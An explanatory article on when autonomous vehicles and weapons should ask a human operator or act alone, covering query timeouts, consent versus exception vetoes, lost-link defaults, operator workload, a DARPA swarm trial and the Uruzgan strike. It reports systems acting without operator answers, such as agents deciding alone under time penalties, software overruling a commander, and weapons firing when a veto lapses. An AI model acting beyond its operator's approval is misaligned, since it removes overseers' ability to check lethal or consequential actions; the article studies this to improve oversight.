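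The calculated value of asking depended heavily on whether the system later took the decision back. For a small meeting with the user in the office, asking and later taking the decision back was worth 41.9 units, acting alone was worth 14.8, and asking and waiting forever was worth −277. For a large meeting with the user away from the department, asking first was worth no more than acting alone.

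Ten people used the system between June and December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. With the new method, the agents never repeated the earlier failures. They chose one long postponement over dozens of short ones, and their remaining mistakes were typically asking a few minutes too early. Some users adapted by coming to meetings a minute or two early in case Friday decided they were late and postponed. Privacy was a problem because the agents posted their users' locations on a web page. *Electric Elves* (Tambe, Bowring and colleagues, 2008) later discussed privacy and office norms among the project's lessons.

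A simple rule was enough where conditions hardly changed. The researchers replaced the whole model for deciding when to close the bidding for a speaker's slot with three lines of code that followed one fixed strategy, and the closing times stayed close to the originals. A fixed time limit on a military vehicle may also work well if its operator's workload and its surroundings stay much the same, but those are the conditions most likely to change in combat.

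The method has two weaknesses that matter more outside an office. It assumes that a user who replies is right, and it plans for each decision separately, although a person with ten queries will answer each one more slowly. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), on language models that pass hard questions to experts, addresses the second with a threshold for asking that depends on the time and the experts' backlog.

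Urgency also affected how often Friday asked. As the researchers raised the penalty for keeping colleagues waiting, Friday at first asked in more situations and then in fewer. At high penalties, waiting for a reply that might not come was too risky, so Friday decided alone even though its decisions were poor. A weapon designed on the same principle would make the most urgent decisions without asking its operator.

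The office users could guard against this by banning an action in chosen situations, such as any decision without the user in the last five minutes before a meeting. The planning algorithm ranks such a ban above every expected gain, and the researchers proved that the software will not break the ban as long as there is a plan that avoids it. The military equivalent would be a ban on firing without an operator's answer, however high the penalty for waiting.

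### When to stop waiting

The best moment to take a decision back follows from the formula for *HA*. Scerri and colleagues note that one can differentiate the expected utility and set the result to zero. Write *G* for *h* − *m*, the amount by which a human answer is better than the machine's own. At the fork in the track, *G* was 5 units. Write *w*(*t*) for the penalty per second of waiting at time *t*, which is the slope of *W*. The derivative is zero when

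*f*(*S*)*G* = (1 − *F*(*S*))*w*(*S*)

Dividing by 1 − *F*(*S*) leaves, on the left, the chance per second that an answer arrives now, given that none has come so far. If answers arrive at a constant rate *λ*, that chance is always *λ*, and the software should wait while

*λG* > *w*(*t*)

Waiting one more second brings a chance *λ* of gaining *G*, so it is worthwhile as long as the expected gain, *λG*, exceeds the penalty for that second.

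Suppose an operator's response times are exponentially distributed with a mean of 20 seconds, so *λ* is 0.05 per second. Let *G* be 10 and let the penalty per second grow as *w*(*t*) = 0.02*t*, perhaps because a vehicle in the open is more likely to be spotted the longer it stays. Then *λG* is 0.5, and *w*(*t*) reaches 0.5 after 25 seconds. By then the operator has answered 1 − *e*^(−25/20), or about 71%, of the queries. For the other 29%, the software should take its default action.

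| Time limit (seconds) | Queries answered in time | Average gain over acting at once |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22% | 2.0 |
| 10 | 39% | 3.2 |
| 25 | 71% | 4.3 |
| 60 | 95% | 3.1 |
| None | 100% | 2.0 |

The gains do not include any penalty for interrupting the operator. In this example, a machine that stops waiting after 5 seconds does exactly as well as one that waits forever.

If every second of waiting does the same harm, *w* is constant and its comparison with *λG* never changes, so the machine should either act at once or wait until the answer comes. Scerri and colleagues reach the same conclusion in general form. A time limit therefore needs a reason, such as a growing danger or an operator who becomes less likely to answer.

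Silence can be such a reason, because it may mean that nobody received the query. Suppose there is a 10% chance from the start that the link has failed. A failed link becomes more likely the longer the silence lasts, so the best limit in the example falls from 25 seconds to about 19. A regular signal between the two ends would show whether the link is working. The full 25 seconds apply if the signal continues, but *λ* is effectively zero if it stops with no prospect of a quick return.

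The simple rule looks only one second ahead, so it fails when an answer becomes more likely with time. The sergeant was busy with another robot for the first 25 seconds and could not have answered then. Under the rule, the robot would have given up immediately, before waiting became worthwhile, because there was no chance of an answer in the next second. Software for that case has to compare whole plans, as the Markov decision process does.

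Making the penalty for waiting grow more slowly changes the result more than fine-tuning the time limit. Suppose that backing up to the wide place cuts the penalty's growth to a quarter, so that *w*(*t*) = 0.005*t*. The best limit rises from 25 to 100 seconds, by which time the operator has answered more than 99% of queries, and the average gain rises from 4.3 to 8.0. The robot should therefore back up before it waits if doing so carries a penalty of less than 3.7 units.

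The same maneuver would add only 0.06 units with an operator who answers in 2 seconds on average, because there is hardly any wait to make safer. It would add about 0.2 units with an operator who averages 200 seconds, because even the longer limit usually expires before the answer arrives. Scerri and colleagues found the same pattern in their model, where a *D* action was most valuable when a reply was neither very likely nor very unlikely.

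### What silence means under consent and exception

If the operator doesn't answer before the timer runs out, a system under management by consent does not take the proposed action, while one under management by exception goes ahead with it, even when both use the same screen, timer and operator.

If the veto period is 10 seconds, the chance that the operator from the example doesn't answer in time is *e*^(−10/20), or about 61%. The designer would have to allow a minute to reduce that chance to 5%. Operators may hurry when they see a countdown, as they did in the experiment by Ruff and colleagues, but an operator who is busy with another vehicle may not see it.

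Suppose a machine makes 100 proposals, 8 of them wrong, and the operator always judges correctly when there is time. If the machine needs the operator's consent within 10 seconds to act, about 36 of the 92 sound proposals go ahead, 56 lapse and no wrong ones are carried out. If it instead acts unless the operator vetoes the proposal within 10 seconds, all 92 sound proposals go ahead, but so do 5 of the wrong ones, because the operator has time to veto only 3.

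Which result is better depends on the consequences of a lapse and of an error. If the proposals are detours around puddles, a lapsed proposal wastes a few minutes and a wrong one wets a wheel, so exception is the sensible choice. If they are targets, the 5 errors may kill people, while most lapsed proposals can be made again. The choice is hardest in defense against an incoming missile, where a lapse may also kill.

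A log of an exception system is also harder to interpret afterwards. An operator who agrees with a proposal doesn't have to do anything, so the log looks the same whether the operator agreed, was distracted or was absent. Under consent, the log shows an approval for each action, though this does not prove that the operator thought about it.

The Joint Air Power Competence Centre (JAPCC), a NATO-accredited military think tank, leans toward consent. JAPCC's *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?* argues that having to approve each action keeps operators engaged and makes them less likely to trust the machine uncritically. It makes an exception for situations with almost no time to react, but those are also the situations in which operators are least likely to veto in time. With the same operator and a 2-second veto period, 90% of proposals would go ahead before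 the operator had answered, so the veto would do little to check the machine.

The difference can also change a weapon's legal category. Under the US definitions, a machine that proposes a target and fires when the timer runs out is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, unless the operator had already chosen that target.

### Choosing a default action

Whoever sets a default action has to weigh how easily somebody can undo it against the danger of doing nothing in the meantime. In the table, holding means staying in place ready to move, as an aircraft does when it circles, and stopping means ending the movement altogether.

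| Default action | Can an operator undo it? | Danger while nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | Yes, while fuel or battery lasts | The vehicle may be in view of the enemy or in the way of others |
| Stop | Usually on level ground, but often not in the air | The vehicle may block a road, and an aircraft must land first |
| Return | Partly, with a loss of time and position | The way back may have become unsafe, and the task remains undone |
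| Continue | Only if the next step is reversible | A mistake grows with nobody there to notice it |
| Pass to another operator | Yes | The vehicle still needs something to do while it waits |

Holding can be dangerous, even though it looks safest because it leaves every option open. An aircraft can circle only until its fuel runs low, and a ground robot on an exposed road may be destroyed while it waits. *Distributed Cognition for AI-supported Remote Operations* (2025) warns that software that stays passive when its operators are cut off can turn one failure into several. Its example is a port whose software loses contact with its remote supervisors while several container ships are approaching.

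Stopping can also do harm. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots that learn, notes that cutting a robot's power may make it drop its load or fall over. It describes a fallback ladder, a ranked list from which the robot takes the best response that does not depend on a failed part. A ground vehicle might slow down under control if its steering and sensors work, and apply a separate emergency brake if they don't. Each step needs its own test, because a vehicle that can brake may still be unable to stand safely on a slope.

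Returning abandons the task, which is usually acceptable when filming but sometimes not during a rescue. The DroneResponse team reversed the default of returning for a drone that has found a sailor in the water. Continuing is reasonable for a vehicle halfway across a bridge, because the next few meters are safer than where it is. For a weapon, continuing is reasonable only up to the last step that somebody can still call off. An armed aircraft loses nothing by tracking a truck without an answer, but it cannot undo a strike.

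Passing the query on works only if another person is reachable. Suppose two operators answer independently, each after 20 seconds on average. If the vehicle asks both at once, the first answer arrives in half the time on average, and the share of 10-second veto periods that go unanswered falls from 61% to 37%. In practice, the same attack may keep both operators busy, and they may send conflicting orders. Scerri and colleagues left parallel requests out of their model, so their software asks one person at a time.

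Sending an alarm does not replace whichever action people choose. Under one sample requirement in *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (2026), a system that passes its safety limit must either take protective action or ask the operator to take control. A robot could meet this requirement by asking and then continuing to drive. The taxonomy covers this gap with a separate requirement that a robot stay in a safe state when a transfer of control fails. *Physical AI* also states that an alert does not establish safety.

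The best default can change several times in one mission. Backing up is right for the battery robot only until the truck is on the track behind it. A single setting chosen before departure cannot cover both cases, so some vehicles need a default for each leg of the route. Lost-link routines on real aircraft and ground vehicles apply these choices with varying success.

### When the operator and the machine disagree

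An answer that arrives in time may still be wrong. In earlier disaster simulations, a human commander's advice sometimes made a team of software agents perform worse. A commander can see the whole city on a map but may not know what is in front of each fire engine. *RIAACT* (Schurr, Marecki and Tambe, 2008) therefore adds a step to the strategy so that the human and machine can try to resolve a disagreement before anyone carries out the decision.

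Settling a disagreement takes an uncertain amount of time, and the attempt is worthless if it misses the deadline. Earlier planners, including the one in Electric Elves, divided time into fixed steps. A planner with long steps can miss the last useful moment, while very short steps make the calculation too slow. RIAACT treats time as continuous and calculates the best action for any number of seconds remaining.

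In a test with six software agents, the resulting plan left a decision with the human if more than 3.6 seconds remained. Otherwise, it passed the decision to the software, which was faster but made worse decisions on average. If the human disagreed with a decision the software had made, trying to settle the dispute was worthwhile only with at least 14.8 seconds left. Settling took 9 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 5 seconds.

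Schurr and colleagues then tested RIAACT in a simulated city fire. A commander had decided where to send six fire engines, the software objected, and 8.7 seconds remained before the fires spread out of control. Across 50 runs per setting, RIAACT saved more buildings than either always obeying or always overruling the commander. Its advantage shrank as disputes took longer, and was smallest when they averaged 12 seconds with little variation.

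The commander was also simulated, and the researchers set a 50% chance that an objection was useful. A real operator under fire might find the objections tiresome or give in to them too easily. Answering each objection also takes up the operator's time while other vehicles wait.

When too little time is left to argue, RIAACT carries out the existing decision. For a weapon, whether that is the safer choice depends on the order being questioned. If the machine questions an order to fire, perhaps because its camera shows a child near the target, it should hold fire when time runs out. It should also hold fire if it was questioning an order to cease fire. A rule that the operator's last order always counts would make the machine fire in the first case.

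### When robots have to rebuild the link before they can ask

All the calculations so far assume that the vehicle can send a query as soon as the software generates it. In a cave or a large building, the robot may first have to find a way to reach its operator. *FlyKites* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for robots that can communicate only at close range and sometimes need a person to steer them, identify an object or push open a door.

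Normally the robots spread out to explore. They meet in pairs at agreed places and times to exchange maps and requests, and the system plans for at least one of them to return to the operator every 60 seconds with the latest information. Requests for help reach the operator the same way. Once the operator knows of a request, the system computes a path from the operator to the robot that needs help and assigns other robots to stand along it as relays. The operator can help only when the chain of relays is complete, and it must stay complete until the job is done.

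In a simulated cave of 65 by 57 meters, eight robots could communicate only within 5 meters and in direct line of sight. They found five tasks that needed help. Tasks were finished an average of 304 seconds after discovery, and the longest took 465 seconds. The robots spent about 131 seconds per task forming a relay chain and returning to exploration afterwards.

| Method | Tasks completed | Average time per task (seconds) | Longest (seconds) |
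|---|---|---|---|
| FlyKites | 100% | 304 | 465 |
| Operator walks to each robot | 100% | 424 | 743 |
| Robots return to exploring between tasks | 100% | 426 | 676 |
| Robots finish exploring before getting help | 100% | 894 | 1,055 |
| Operator stays in one place | 60% | No limit | No limit |

The last row shows that the operator's position can determine whether help is possible. With the operator at the entrance, the team had too few robots to reach two of the tasks. In a second simulation, the operator walked along the chain, which freed two relay robots on one task and five on another to resume exploring. Zhang and colleagues also tested the system with three real ground robots in an office. The robots had a working chain after 294 seconds and had dealt with both requests after 523.

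Asking for help this way takes other robots away from their work, and the penalty *k* for interrupting the operator does not include this disruption. It also takes so long that most queries would not be worth sending. At the fork in the track, waiting 304 seconds would do more harm than taking the wrong track. Such help makes sense for a robot that cannot go on without it, such as one in front of a closed door.

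The simulation did not include an enemy trying to break the chain of relays. In combat, stationary relays at known positions would be vulnerable, and losing any one of them would cut the operator off halfway through the task. Each relay therefore needs its own default action, and so does the robot at the far end, which may be under manual control with its own planning suspended when the link fails.

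## How many vehicles one operator can answer for

The earlier examples took the operator's response time as given, but it depends on how many vehicles compete for the same person's attention. With *NT* for neglect time and *IT* for interaction time, the basic formula for fan-out, the number of vehicles one operator can manage, is

*FO* = *NT* / *IT* + 1

Suppose each robot performs acceptably for 120 seconds without attention, and the operator then needs 20 seconds to put it right. While one robot works alone, the operator can spend 20 seconds on each of six others and return to the first just in time, so the fan-out is 7.

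The number of robots one operator can handle depends on what performance counts as acceptable. If the robots could meet a stricter standard for only 60 seconds on their own, the fan-out would drop to 4. Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, point out that a shorter interaction is not always more efficient. Cutting each interaction to 10 seconds would raise the fan-out to 13 if the robots still ran for as long on their own. But if the hasty instructions kept a robot going for only 40 seconds, the fan-out would be 5, lower than it was with the longer interactions.

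### Adding the time that vehicles wait

The basic formula assumes that the operator turns to each robot the moment it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add the waiting times that Mitchell and colleagues had identified. The wait while the operator works on a problem counts as part of *IT*. The time in the queue and the time lost to unnoticed problems, which they call a loss of situation awareness, together make up *WT*:

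*FO* = *NT* / (*IT* + *WT*) + 1

If each robot in the example waits 20 seconds for attention, the fan-out falls from 7 to 4 (120 / 40 + 1).

Cummings and Mitchell offer this as an upper limit, not a forecast. Even as a limit it is awkward to use, because *WT* depends on the number of vehicles. A designer who measures waits with seven robots may calculate a limit of four, but with four robots the queue would be shorter and the same calculation would give a higher limit.

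To measure the waits, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated aircraft on strikes against air defenses. Nine were active-duty officers or in officer training, and nine had some piloting experience, but none had operated drones in service. After 90 to 120 minutes of training, each person completed two 30-minute sessions, one with 7 events that required a change of plan and one with 13. They also had to answer questions from a simulated superior.

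Each participant used one of four planning displays, with three people per display. The simplest was a table of target times. The second showed the same schedule as a colored timeline. The third added warnings of busy periods ahead and recommended ways to avoid them. With the fourth, the system armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds, an arrangement called management by exception.

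As in the earlier MIT report, unnoticed problems caused the most waiting. Aircraft waited an average of 264 seconds when the operator had not noticed a problem, 82 seconds while the operator worked on one, and 35 seconds in the queue. Unnoticed problems made up 63% of all waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. Typically, the operator forgot to fire at a target and left the aircraft circling, or did not redirect an aircraft flying into a threat area.

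When Cummings and Mitchell put the waiting times from the harder session into the formula, the predicted capacity fell by 36% to 67%, depending on the display. The smallest fall, 36%, came with management by exception, in which the computer handled arming and firing. This left operators with less to do, but they still had to notice when a route or schedule needed changing, and they often noticed late.

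The 36% figure is a drop in the calculated limit on how many aircraft one operator can handle. Everyone supervised four aircraft throughout, so the experiment did not show that people can handle 36% fewer. Only three people used each display, so one inattentive participant could shift the result for that display considerably, and the overall effect of the display on unnoticed waiting was not statistically significant. The software also counted operators as unaware of a problem whenever one existed and they were not doing anything, even if they were thinking about it without touching the mouse.

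An alert can shorten the wait if the machine detects its own problem. In Crandall and Cummings's simulated maze, a warning appeared beside a robot's button when the robot had reached its destination, had found its object or was running out of time. If no warning appeared, it meant only that the software rated the robot's progress as satisfactory.

### How queues grow

Fan-out treats the vehicles as if they took turns. If queries arrive at random, some arrive while the operator is busy, and the delay rises steeply as spare time runs out. In the simplest queueing model, *s* is the average time needed to deal with a query and *ρ* is utilization, the share of time the operator is busy. The average time from the arrival of a query to its answer is

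*s* / (1 − *ρ*)

If a query takes 15 seconds of work on average and the operator is busy 75% of the time, the average answer takes 15 / 0.25, or 60 seconds, including 45 seconds in the queue. When the operator is busy 90% of the time, the average is 150 seconds. The last column below gives the share of answers that take more than 80 seconds, the decision window of the robot at the rubble.

| Operator busy | Queries per minute | Average time to an answer (seconds) | Answers that take over 80 seconds |
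|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 30 | 7% |
| 70% | 2.8 | 50 | 20% |
| 75% | 3.0 | 60 | 26% |
| 90% | 3.6 | 150 | 59% |
| 95% | 3.8 | 300 | 77% |

A 20% increase in queries, from 3.0 to 3.6 per minute, makes the average answer take two and a half times as long. An operator who copes well with nine vehicles may therefore fall badly behind with eleven.

The model assumes that queries arrive independently at a constant average rate, that the time to handle each one follows an exponential distribution (many short jobs and a few long ones), and that one operator answers them in order of arrival. Real operations depart from all of these assumptions, which can make delays longer or shorter than the model predicts.

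Queries tend to come in bursts because one event, such as an ambush or a restored link, can affect several vehicles at once. Ten queries in five minutes keep an operator busy only half the time. If they arrive at random, the average wait for an answer is about 30 seconds. If all ten arrive at once, the average is 82.5 seconds and the last answer takes 150. Average utilization is 50% in both cases, so logging it would not reveal the longer delays.

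The queue is shorter when queries take similar amounts of time to answer. If every query took exactly 15 seconds to answer, the average response time at 75% utilization, including waiting, would be 37.5 seconds instead of 60. Operators under pressure can also answer urgent queries first, hurry, or ignore some queries, and each of these makes the queue shorter than the model predicts, though hurried answers may be less useful. The model also leaves out fatigue and the effort of switching between vehicles, both of which slow operators down.

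The queue is also limited when the group of vehicles is fixed, because a vehicle that is already waiting usually does not send a second query. The table tests the fan-out example with a version of the model that allows for this. Neglect time still averages 120 seconds and interaction time 20 seconds, but both vary at random. A vehicle counts as below standard from when it needs help until the operator has finished with it.

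| Vehicles | Operator busy | Average wait before the operator starts (seconds) | Time each vehicle is below standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 0 | 14% |
| 4 | 53% | 11 | 20% |
| 5 | 64% | 16 | 23% |
| 6 | 74% | 23 | 26% |
| 7 | 81% | 32 | 30% |
| 10 | 96% | 69 | 43% |

With the seven vehicles that the basic formula allows, each one is below standard 30% of the time, about twice as much as when the operator has only one vehicle. The table shows no point at which the operator suddenly fails. How many vehicles to assign depends on how much harm a vehicle suffers during those 32 seconds, which may be none for a robot parked behind a wall and a great deal for one in the open.

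Sharing vehicles among several operators is another way to shorten the queue. *Predictive Model for Workload in Remote Operators During sUAS Contingency Scenarios* (Chandarana, Shyr and Tyson, 2023) describes this approach for small drones, with a group of operators sharing a larger pool of aircraft. Suppose two operators with separate queues are each busy 75% of the time, and a query takes an average of 60 seconds to be answered, including the wait. If they share one queue, the average falls to about 34 seconds, because neither operator sits idle while the other has a backlog. This advantage can disappear if operators need time to get familiar with a vehicle they have not been watching. An extra 5 seconds per query would keep both operators busy 100% of the time, and the backlog would keep growing.

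### The 70% limit and attempts to pace the work

Designers often try to keep operators busy no more than 70% of the time. Cummings and Mitchell write that performance is significantly worse above that level and cite three studies, one of which Cummings co-wrote. Their own experiment did not test the limit. They also call this percentage, known as utilization, a gross measure because it lumps different kinds of work together.

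In the queueing calculation, delays grow steadily as utilization rises through 70%, with no jump at that point. The highest acceptable utilization depends on the decision window. With 15-second queries, a fifth of the answers are late at 70% utilization if the window is 80 seconds, but fewer than 1% are late if it is five minutes. If people's performance really does change at 70%, something other than queueing, such as fatigue or loss of attention, must cause it.

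Staying below the limit does not ensure that operators notice problems, either. In the four-aircraft experiment, the longest waits built up while operators appeared idle. Cummings and Mitchell note that people can lose track of a situation through boredom and complacency as well as overwork. The 70% figure is reasonable for a first estimate of staffing, and in the last table it would allow five vehicles, but it is little help in judging whether an operator would supervise those five well.

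A system can also pace the work by moving tasks away from busy periods. Suppose eight of the ten queries in the burst are about routine battery changes that can wait several minutes. If the software shows the two urgent queries first, the operator answers them after 15 and 30 seconds. Pacing cannot help if all ten are urgent.

The third display in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment was meant to help operators pace their work, but it backfired. It highlighted periods when several aircraft would need attention at once and suggested delaying some attacks. Its users became absorbed in perfecting the schedule, which added another task to their workload. A recommended change sometimes solved one conflict and created another, and a request to delay an attack needed approval. In the harder session, users of this display took longer to notice problems than users of management by exception, and difficult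 changes of plan piled up near the end.

Software can instead adjust its own behavior without requiring the operator to plan anything. Adams, whose field study appears below, describes laboratory work by Heard and colleagues in which people supervised only one simulated remotely piloted aircraft. The system estimated their workload from body sensors and changed how much the automation did or how it communicated with them, and overall performance improved.

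The number of vehicles can change during a mission, and the operator's workload may not adjust immediately. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 online participants seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colors. One drone disappeared partway through each clip, and participants had to name its color and rate their workload from 1 to 7. Compared with when the number of drones had not changed, ratings tended to be equal or higher when a clip had two fewer drones than the one before, and equal or lower when it had two more. These differences were modest and faded once the number changed by eight or more. At a change of eight, however, accuracy fell after increases and rose after decreases.

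The result suggests that taking two drones away from an overloaded operator may not bring immediate relief. Hunt and colleagues propose adding vehicles in small steps but removing them in large ones, to reset the operator's state of mind. Seven-second clips are weak evidence for this proposal. Their participants gave no orders and answered no queries, and Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that software could do most of this kind of monitoring while operators assign tasks and handle new problems.

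### One commander and a swarm of 100

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) tested much larger groups in its OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET) program. Two teams of contractors flew and drove swarms through mock towns at military training sites. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023) describes a system built to let one operator deploy up to 250 vehicles. Its final fleet had 139 small multi-rotor drones and 44 ground robots, 183 vehicles in all. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another OFFSET system, intended to let one operator command more than 150.

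In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) measured the workload of the two people who took turns commanding the first of these systems at the final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021. They concluded that one person can supervise a swarm of that size, but the commander's job had little in common with answering queries from 100 vehicles.

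The commander wore a virtual-reality headset that displayed the town as a model on a table. Before each mission, the team prepared a plan that sent groups of vehicles to survey different areas. The commander started each part of the plan with a signal and then gave further orders, such as to survey a particular building. Software chose suitable vehicles nearby, and each vehicle planned its own route. A vehicle blocked by others tried to find its own way out. Drones that had finished a task or been put out of action flew back to the launch area without needing the commander's approval.

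Printed markers stood in for enemies, civilians and explosives. The vehicles' cameras read each marker and the software looked up what it represented, so nobody had to judge from a blurred picture whether a person was armed. The team had tried live video at earlier exercises, but it was of little use outdoors because the images were poor, the network was slow and vehicles often lost contact. Adams and colleagues expect that even a few video feeds would increase the commander's workload. A commander who had to select targets from images, as the US definition of a semi-autonomous weapon requires, would have had a much harder job.

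To measure workload, the researchers recorded heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and background noise. Neural networks turned the recordings into a score every five seconds, but they had been trained on a different task, supervising one simulated aircraft. Scores of 60 or more counted as overload. Over 12 shifts, 377 of the 12,181 usable scores, or about 3%, reached that level, though the share varied widely between shifts.

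| Period | Vehicles available | Commanders | Scores in the overload range |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 16, 35 minutes with official visitors watching | 91 real | 1 | 16% |
| November 16, rest of the shift | 91 real, 30 simulated | 1 | 5% |
| November 17, midday shift with high winds and network failures | Varied, up to 125 simulated | 1 | 6% |
| November 18, afternoon | 140 real, 50 simulated | 2 (1 measured) | 0% |

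During the visit, the plan was to launch everything at once and keep as many vehicles moving as possible. The commander normally gave blocked vehicles time to resolve the problem on their own, but with visitors watching, he or she began issuing orders sooner, and the workload score rose. Later in the same shift, the score stayed in the overload range for 3 minutes and 35 seconds while the commander tried to work out which vehicles were still active and which drones needed new batteries.

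The longest overload of the exercise, 4 minutes and 15 seconds, came the next day, when the network kept failing. The team had just switched to 30 simulated vehicles, far fewer than in most other shifts, and the commander was trying to give them orders that the system failed to carry out. In this case, the commander's workload had more to do with the malfunctioning system than with the size of the swarm.

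The commanders' own accounts support this. One described feeling overloaded when the software could not be trusted to choose vehicles and they had to be picked one by one. In one such case, the order had to go only to simulated drones, because launching a real one could have endangered the safety crew. At another point, the position data was at least half a minute old. "We were flying blind," the commander said. Both commanders also found that talking to other team members added to the load, because they had to turn their attention away from the swarm and find their place again afterward.

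The workload scores could be wrong in either direction. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers filled in the visual part of the workload with an average from a model of another task. Because the job is mostly looking, this may have hidden peaks in workload. Stress raised the commanders' heart and breathing rates, which made the estimated physical workload too high. The noise meter failed most of the time, and the team replaced the missing readings with random values drawn around the average. The commanders' own ratings, collected about every ten minutes, were generally lower than the scores. On November 17, the experimenters missed the rating that would have coincided with the overload at 12:40.

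The participants were also far from typical operators. Both had helped develop the system since 2017 and used its interface for several hours a week. The swarm needed only one commander, but many other people kept it running by replacing batteries, watching for safety hazards, running the software that passed on orders and telling the commander which plans to carry out.

The figure of 100 also needs qualification. On November 16, after the visitors left, a single commander deployed 103 different vehicles, but some were simulated and they were not all active at once. The shift with 140 real vehicles had two commanders, who divided the area between them and deployed 110 vehicles in all. The commander whose workload was measured said the arrangement made the job easier, while the other found it harder because of the extra conversation and the need to coordinate near the boundary.

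The exercise therefore supports a narrower claim than the title suggests. One well-trained person can direct a large swarm through group orders if the vehicles rarely need individual attention. If each query takes 15 seconds, as in the earlier calculation, and the operator is to be busy no more than 75% of the time, each of 100 vehicles could send a query only once every 33 minutes. The drones at Fort Campbell had to land for new batteries after 10 to 20 minutes, so most flights would have had to pass without a query.

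### The Uruzgan strike

An operator can also struggle with a single aircraft. On February 21, 2010, US helicopters attacked three vehicles in Afghanistan's Uruzgan province after a Predator drone crew and troops on the ground mistook them for an insurgent convoy. The vehicles were carrying more than 30 civilians. According to U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010), the attack killed up to 23 people and injured 12.

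The Predator's crew worked at an Air Force base in Nevada. Shanker and Richtel (2011) reported in the New York Times article *In New Military, Data Overload Can Be Deadly* that the crew was watching the drone's video while taking part in dozens of text-message and radio exchanges with intelligence analysts and troops. Army and Air Force officials told the newspaper that information overload was an underlying reason the crew failed to pass on crucial information about who was in the group.

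The official findings describe the failure differently, and their published summary does not mention overload. Major General Timothy McHale, who led the investigation, found that the drone crew had reported inaccurately and had "ignored or downplayed" information that the convoy was anything other than an attacking force. The commander of the ground force believed that the vehicles were trying to outflank his unit, but he did not clearly understand who was in them or where they were heading. Command posts in Afghanistan should have checked this belief but failed to analyze the situation properly. A statement by the US Air Force (2010) lists communication, information exchange, experience and decision-making as the problem areas.

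The ground commander let the situation develop for several hours before deciding. *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, an account that draws on the investigation's records, reports that a gunship crew warned at 5:31 a.m. that it had fuel to stay only five more minutes. The commander judged that the vehicles were still too far away and let the gunship go, so the Predator was left to keep watch. The Los Angeles Times, in *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010), quotes the investigation's finding that the time gained by his patience "was wasted."

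Overload could explain why a crew member missed a message, or why nobody fitted scattered reports together. It is a weaker explanation for why the crew downplayed the most important message. Analysts studying the video reported two children, and according to *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, the crew read this message and passed it on as "possible children." Overload alone would also probably make a crew miss messages regardless of their content, but the investigation found that this crew discounted the information that pointed to civilians. People under heavy load may rely more on what they already expect, so overload could have strengthened the crew's belief that the convoy was hostile. But it does not explain where that belief came from, or why command posts that were not flying the drone failed to question it.

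Fewer messages might have helped the crew, but a limit on vehicles per operator would have made no difference, because several people were operating one aircraft, which is well within any fan-out estimate. The formulas count vehicles and the time each one needs, while much of this crew's work came from people asking questions, sending reports and waiting for replies.

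## Whether a hurried approval is a judgment

The earlier calculations assumed that an operator's answer is usually better than the machine's own choice. That is true only if the operator can tell the machine's good proposals from its bad ones. An operator who has ten seconds and sees only the machine's display may approve both alike.

Suppose a machine proposes 1,000 targets, 900 of them correct. The table compares four hypothetical operators.

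| Operator | Correct proposals approved | Wrong proposals approved | Share of approvals that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 900 | 100 | 90.0% |
| Rejects half at random | 450 | 50 | 90.0% |
| Glances at the machine's display | 855 | 80 | 91.4% |
| Checks against another source | 855 | 20 | 97.7% |

When the operator rejects half of the proposals at random, the remaining targets are no more likely to be correct than before, even though the operator looks strict. Let *g* be the share of correct proposals that an operator approves, and *b* the share of wrong ones. An approval multiplies the odds that a proposal is correct by *g*/*b*. For the operator who checks another source, that ratio is 0.95/0.20, or 4.75, so the odds rise from 9 to 1 to about 43 to 1. When the ratio is 1, an approval adds no information about whether the proposal is correct.

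### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its performance warrants. An operator may accept a wrong recommendation, or miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, the sergeant with three robots might approve a detour into a ditch because a robot suggested it, or overlook a robot drifting off course because there was no alert.

Time pressure encourages the bias because accepting a proposal is quicker than checking it. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Cummings, Boussemart and colleagues tested whether people planning missile strikes rely more on automation when they are short of time. Participants under time pressure used the software significantly more often, but their problem-solving strategies did not change significantly. Using a good tool more in a hurry is sensible, so the result does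 not show that they trusted it too much.

A long record of success also discourages checking. If a machine makes 20 proposals a day and errs once in 2,000, its operator encounters an error about once every 100 days, so on nearly all days checking takes effort and changes nothing.

Display design matters because a symbol labeled "missile" looks the same whether the software is 99% or 60% sure. Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, found that operators tended to treat all probabilities alike when the display did not show uncertainty. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from the Georgetown University research center CSET, concludes that interfaces contribute to automation bias even in highly trained users such as pilots.

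### Experiments on consent and exception

Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) compared manual control, management by consent and management by exception in a simulated search for targets, varying the quality of the decision aid and the number of aircraft. Operators performed best under management by consent. Cummings and Mitchell write that operators were also most aware of the situation under consent, but that a follow-up study found no difference. Mitchell and colleagues write that the finding of no difference came first, but neither account gives management by exception the advantage.

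In the MIT experiment with four simulated strike aircraft, Mitchell and colleagues tested management by exception, in which the software fired unless the operator vetoed the shot. The operator remained responsible for judging whether each strike was still appropriate. Management by exception did best on several measures of performance, but it also led to more cases in which an aircraft destroyed a friendly target by mistake.

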